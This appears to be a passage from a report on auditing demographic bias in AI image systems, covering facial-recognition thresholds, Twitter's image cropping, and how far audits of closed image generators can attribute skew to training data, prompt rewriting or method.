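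Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained when a higher, more accurate threshold produced fewer potential suspects, and got the change reversed. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%.

Who the police search for also affects who appears among the wrong candidates. When the laboratory weighted all six groups equally at a threshold of 0.70, Black women were 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men were 4%. When it weighted the searches by arrest numbers, Black women fell to 9% and white men rose to 29%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of searches can matter more than algorithmic bias. But Black women were only about 1% of the arrests and white men about 69%, so Black women were still about nine times as common among the wrong candidates as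 among the people arrested, while white men were less than half as common.

These results apply to one version of the software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec released that version in 2020 and has updated the software several times since. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) also used its volunteers' photographs to test an algorithm from another company, Idemia, that the government intends to use in a new national service. Testing two products on the same photographs can show how much the choice of product matters, but not why.

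### Cropping to the single highest score

Software can also turn a small difference in scores into a larger disparity without a threshold. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic previews seemed to crop pictures of two people to the lighter-skinned one. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, who worked at Twitter, investigated this in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) and published their code so outsiders could repeat the tests.

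Twitter's model predicted how much each point in a picture would attract people's eyes, and the software cropped around the single point with the highest score. To test it, Yee and colleagues placed photographs of two celebrities side by side, one from each of two groups, and recorded whose picture contained that point. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. The software favoured women over men and, by a smaller margin, white people over Black people. The largest gap they describe was between white women and Black men, where the software favoured the white woman in 63.5% of pairs.

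An invented example shows how a small difference in scores can produce such a result. Suppose that white women's highest scores average 0.52 and Black men's 0.50, and that the difference varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.058. If the differences follow a bell curve, the woman has the higher score with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.52-0.50}{0.058}\right) \approx 63.5\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores varied half as much, she would win about 75% of the time. Choosing between the two people at random, in proportion to their scores, would favour her only about 51% of the time. PULSE exaggerated majorities for a similar reason.

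Yee and colleagues call this effect argmax bias, after the mathematical term for choosing the option with the highest value. They argue that popularity makes it worse, because everyone who shares a picture gets the same crop. But they left measuring how much of the disparity argmax bias caused to later work. Choosing crops at random would also have a drawback, since the same picture could get a different crop each time.

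In another experiment, the researchers scored each photograph separately and then compared the highest scores. The preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women over Black women shrank, but the preference for women over men remained. The model was therefore responding to the combined picture, and the researchers suspect that light skin stood out against the mostly dark backgrounds. An informal test by a Twitter user on plain white backgrounds had favoured Black people, which fits this explanation. The disparity persisted when all the photographs had the same height, so the black padding added beside shorter pictures can't have caused it.

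In May 2021, Twitter stopped using the model to crop pictures. The model had learned from three datasets of where people looked in images. If those viewers looked more at women or lighter-skinned people, the model could have learned that preference from them. Yee and colleagues did not examine this possibility, even though the datasets were public.

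## What an audit of a closed image service can establish

A customer of a closed image service sees the finished pictures and perhaps a rewritten prompt, but not the training data or the model's weights. That is enough to measure a skew but not to find its cause, as two hypothetical services illustrate.

Service A learned from pictures of surgeons that were 12% women, and it copies that share. Service B learned from pictures that were 30% women, and its method sharpens the imbalance until women are 12% of the output. If an auditor requests $n$ pictures from either service, and each picture is an independent draw, the probability of getting $k$ women is

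$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,0.12^{k}\,0.88^{\,n-k}.$$

The formula is the same for both services. By Bayes' rule, a result that is equally probable under two explanations leaves the odds between them unchanged. An auditor who starts out thinking the data is twice as likely as the method to have caused the bias should still think so after a million pictures, because the extra pictures only make the 12% more precise.

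Testing more occupations doesn't help either, because whatever shares the auditor measures, some set of training data would have led B's method to produce them. Suppose B's method raises the odds of drawing a woman to the power 2.35, so that training pictures with 30% women lead to output with 12%. If both services draw 95% of nurses as women, then A learned from pictures of nurses that were 95% women and B from pictures that were 78% women.

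Further access can separate the two services, but only if it reaches the part that differs:

| Test | Women, service A | Women, service B |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 12% | 12% |
| Guidance off, if guidance does the sharpening | 12% | 30% |
| Prompt sent without rewriting, if a rewriter does the sharpening | 12% | 30% |
| Count of the training pictures | 12% | 30% |
| Retraining on 50% women | 50% | 50% |
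| Retraining on 40% women | 40% | 28% |

A rewriter could produce B's result by adding "man" to 60% of requests. Women would still appear in 30% of the images from the other 40%, which is 12% of the total. If the share stays at 12% when the auditor turns off rewriting, the service could still be B, with the sharpening somewhere else.

The retraining rows are based on the assumption that B's method follows the odds rule. Retraining on balanced data then brings both services to an even split, removing the whole 38-point gap, because there is no majority left to exaggerate. This test is enough for a developer who wants to know whether new data would work. To find out whether the method exaggerates a majority, the auditor has to retrain on data that is still unequal.

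### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access adds the weights and the ability to fine-tune them. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. They argue that a black-box auditor can't study the parts of a system separately, such as a filter and the model behind it, while an auditor with the training data can trace problems back to that data. Most of their examples concern attacks on language models, but the argument about separate parts applies equally to services A and B.

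Other writers use the same colours differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access, and uses "grey-box" for access to logs and to the prompts in force. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) keeps training data out of white-box access. A report of a "white-box audit" may therefore come from someone who never saw a training picture, so it is clearer to list what the auditor had:

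| Access | Strongest claim about a skew |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Its size, and how it changes with the user's wording |
| Settings and rewritten prompts | The effect of each setting the auditor can change, including rewriting if it can be turned off |
| Weights | The effect of the sampler, of guidance and of corrections to one part of the model |
| Weights and training data | How far the output departs from comparable training pictures |
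| Ability to retrain | The effect of replacing the data or the training method |

Later papers defend black-box testing as a starting point without claiming that it finds causes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access "minimally necessary" because it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit and works however that system is built. This is an advantage with image services, because an auditor given the weights without the rewriter and the filters could describe the model accurately and still be wrong about the pictures that customers get. *Frontier AI Auditing* prefers a minimum that includes adjustable settings, and notes that deeper access is still rare and depends on the developer's goodwill. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that nobody sees everything. A company's own staff have the deepest technical access, but outside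 researchers and users may notice behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

Companies often refuse deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce that risk, such as letting auditors work in a secure room at the company, or having them write a test using a mock model and mock data, which the company then runs on the real ones. Telling service A from service B this way would require very little disclosure, because the auditor's program would count the women among the training pictures of surgeons and return only one number.

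### What recent audits claim about causes

In spring 2024, the research organisation AlgorithmWatch generated 8,700 pictures of German candidates for the European Parliament. It put each candidate's name into four gender-neutral prompts, in English and German, and sent them to DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney (Kayser-Bril, *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*). The developer interface showed that DALL·E 3 had rewritten the prompts. The rewritten version of a prompt about Martin Häusling having dinner with his staff described four companions, each with a stated gender and ethnicity, including a Black woman and a Hispanic man. This is direct evidence that the service added demographic details the user hadn't written.

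The rest of the article's title says that the companies make the biases worse. The experiment can't support this, because the team chose not to count gender, age or race and didn't compare pictures with and without rewriting. Kayser-Bril also suggests that DALL·E gets information from online sources, because it described Alexandra Geese as a politician when the prompt didn't mention politics. But a language model could have learned who she was from its training text.

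Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, did count. In March and April 2025 they asked three services for a "color portrait photograph" of a person, and then of a competent person, with 64 pictures from each service per prompt:

| Prompt | Women, DALL·E 3 | Women, Stable Diffusion XL | Women, Midjourney 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
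| "a person" | 48.4% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| "a competent person" | 28.1% | 0% | 42.2% |

The audit supports one causal claim, that adding the word "competent" lowered the share of women, by 50 points on average. The explanations for the other results are guesses. Weinmann and colleagues call training data the main predictor of what a generator produces, but they didn't examine any. They also suggest that measures against bias, such as OpenAI's, may have caused the surplus of women in the first row, but OpenAI's DALL·E 3 is the only one of the three services that had no surplus. They further suggest that the phrase "color portrait" itself leads to more images of women, which would be easy to test from outside by changing the phrase.

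"Algorithmic bias" can mean output that underrepresents a group or shows it in stereotyped ways, but readers can easily take the term to mean that the algorithm is to blame. *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) reports that portraits of people in science and technology jobs showed almost only white men, most of them older. According to Weinmann and colleagues, those portraits were all made with Midjourney in 2023, so the result describes one service as it was then. The paper's second study, with 495 participants, found that people judged pictures of college students less biased if told that AI had made them, so viewers' impressions are a poor substitute for counting who appears in the pictures.

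*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* acknowledges that OpenAI's secrecy makes it hard to say whether data or architecture explains the differences between models, but later contradicts this by calling the algorithms "simply mirrors" of their training data. Its own evidence counts against the later claim. DALL·E 3 drew more women than men for 28 of 30 prompts, including 82% women for surgeons, and the service revised every prompt. It changed "A Doctor" to describe a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. When the researchers added an instruction not to change the prompt, the service still changed it, this time to describe a Middle Eastern man. The researchers could have counted how many of the revised surgeon prompts specified a woman to show how much of the 82% came from rewriting.

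More recent services can differ just as sharply. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) compared 1,600 pictures from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image with 1,600 from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, all generated in January 2026. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". DeepFace labelled 93.7% of the people in Google's pictures as women and 70.6% of those in OpenAI's as men. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its data, while OpenAI's model may have stayed closer to uncurated web pictures.

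Both explanations are possible, but other results in the same audit fit them badly. About 96% of the people in each service's images looked white, so a correction at Google would have had to change gender greatly while barely affecting race. OpenAI's service produced 0.8% women for "a human being" but 72.5% for "someone". A general lean towards men in web pictures doesn't explain that reversal, but a hidden rewriter might, and so might the captions that tend to contain each word. Balestri did establish that a change of wording can shift the share of women by about 72 percentage points, whereas Girrbach and colleagues found no significant effect from similar changes in five open models.

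Researchers sometimes treat a model as closed even when they could look inside it. *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) tested 103 downloadable models using only their outputs. It found that bias had fallen among general-purpose models, and attributed this to broader training data in one passage and to larger datasets, better architectures and careful curation together in another. The prompts asked for objects, not people, so the trend is weak evidence about demographic skew.

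The newest large audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, October 2026), is more careful. It used 27 systems, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney 8, to generate 51,300 faces. It measured how attractive the people looked, not how many came from each group. In every system, faces from prompts for white people scored higher on both main automated measures than faces from prompts for Black or Nigerian people.

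The scoring software might itself have favoured white faces, so the audit also ran it on photographs of real people. On one measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures. Bias in the software is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in the generated pictures, although the software could still respond differently to generated faces.

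Alvero and colleagues also compared successive versions of Midjourney. The difference in attractiveness between generated and real faces shrank from version 6 to version 8 by the automated measures, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale in human ratings. The researchers don't attribute either trend to a cause, because a new release can change the training data, tuning, filters and architecture at once.

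A randomised experiment supports the causal claim about viewers. In it, 570 people were randomly assigned to see job applicants with real, retouched or AI-generated faces, mixed in with twelve real applicants who were the same for everyone. People who saw the AI faces would have interviewed 72.5% of those twelve, compared with 77.4% for people who saw only unretouched real faces. The AI faces had been selected for high attractiveness, so typical output might have less effect.

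### Updates, refusals and personalised pictures

A company can change its service in the middle of an audit. Suppose an auditor measures 12% women on Monday with prompt rewriting on, and 20% on Friday with it off. If the company replaced the model on Wednesday, and the new one draws 20% women with or without rewriting, the auditor could wrongly attribute the increase to turning rewriting off. Alternating the two conditions from one request to the next avoids this mistake, because an update then affects both.

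Repeating an audit can miss real changes if each round includes too few pictures. Weinmann and colleagues collected their pictures in two rounds, four weeks apart, to check that the results weren't a brief fluctuation. But each round had only 32 pictures per prompt and service, so a share near 50% would have to move by about 25 percentage points before the change could be distinguished from chance.

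Refusals can distort a count in the same way as discarding unreadable pictures. If a filter blocks a larger share of the pictures of women than of men, the auditor counts too few women. AlgorithmWatch's sample was missing only 40 pictures, less than half a per cent, but almost all of them were for prompts in German. Auditors should therefore report refusals for each prompt and language.

Auditors also discard some pictures. Weinmann and colleagues replaced 59 Midjourney portraits, nearly one in five of those made for the prompts "man" and "woman", because the face was missing, covered or turned too far away. They were measuring head tilt, so their result for Midjourney applies only to faces that were easy to see.

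The pictures may also depend on who asks. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* tested Emu, Meta's generator, through WhatsApp on reset phones. With a Pakistani phone number, 86% of the pictures of "a politician" contained a Pakistani flag. With a Ghanaian number, the flags were Ghanaian. Meta hasn't confirmed that it uses such information, but if a phone number can change the flag, it may also change the perceived race of the politician. An auditor who uses one account measures the default for that account, so it is better to create several new accounts in each country, divide the prompts among them at random and report how much the results vary.

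### What companies have to disclose

The European Union and California now require companies to publish information about training data. In the EU, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act imposes this duty on providers of general-purpose AI models, so it covers an image generator only if the generator counts as such a model. Providers use the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) to identify themselves and the model, and to describe the types of data, their overall size and "other characteristics". The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the aim as a "common minimal baseline" of public information. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to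 the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2025). An older generator may therefore not have a summary yet.

California's AB 2013 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers systems that generate images, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence*. Section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, which the law added, requires developers of systems released since the start of 2022 to post documentation about the training data on their websites, including a "high-level summary of the datasets". They must do so again before releasing a substantial modification.

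Neither requirement is designed to provide the figures that attribution needs. Services A and B could both truthfully report two billion captioned pictures from the web. A general statement about demographics wouldn't separate them either, because A and B could have the same overall share of women and differ only in their pictures of surgeons. To compare the data with the output, an auditor would need at least:

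- the number of training pictures for the occupation, and the share that show women;
- the same share for pictures whose captions don't mention gender, as neutral prompts don't;
- the effect of any filtering or weighting on these shares;
- the method used to label gender, with its error rates.

A company could publish all of this without releasing a single picture.

If a skew changes between two audits, the disclosures may show that the company also changed its data around that time. The EU template includes links to earlier versions of the summary, and California requires new documentation for a substantial modification. This timing wouldn't establish that the new data caused the change, because the company may have altered the rewriter or the training method in the same release.

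### Wording a finding

The examples below use the invented surgeon generator, which by default depicts women in 12% of its images. Each example gives the strongest conclusion the evidence supports and states what remains unknown.

| Access | Wording |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | "From 1 to 7 March, women made up 12% of 1,000 pictures of surgeons (95% interval 10–14%). The service refused 3% of requests. We did not test the cause." |
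| Settings and rewritten prompts | "Turning prompt rewriting off raised the share of women from 12% to 20%, with both conditions tested in alternation. Rewriting lowers the share by 8 points at these settings. We don't know what causes the remaining gap." |
| Weights | "With the weights and prompts fixed, turning guidance off raised the share from 12% to 26%. The remaining gap from an even split may come from the data, the training method or both." |
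| Weights and training data | "Women are 30% of comparable training pictures and 26% of the output with guidance off. The output is 4 points below the data. We have not tested how far different data would change it." |
| Ability to retrain | "In five training runs, balanced data raised the average share from 12% to 47%, with the method unchanged. Replacing the original data removed 35 of the 38 points between the output and an even split." |

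An auditor who has only a service's outputs can accurately report what it draws, for example "the service draws women in 12% of its pictures of surgeons". Saying that the service "amplifies" a bias or "reflects its training data" requires a comparison with the training data. A comparison with the workforce supports only the claim that the service shows a smaller share of women than the workforce has. "Overcorrects" implies that the auditor knows a correction exists and has seen the output without it.
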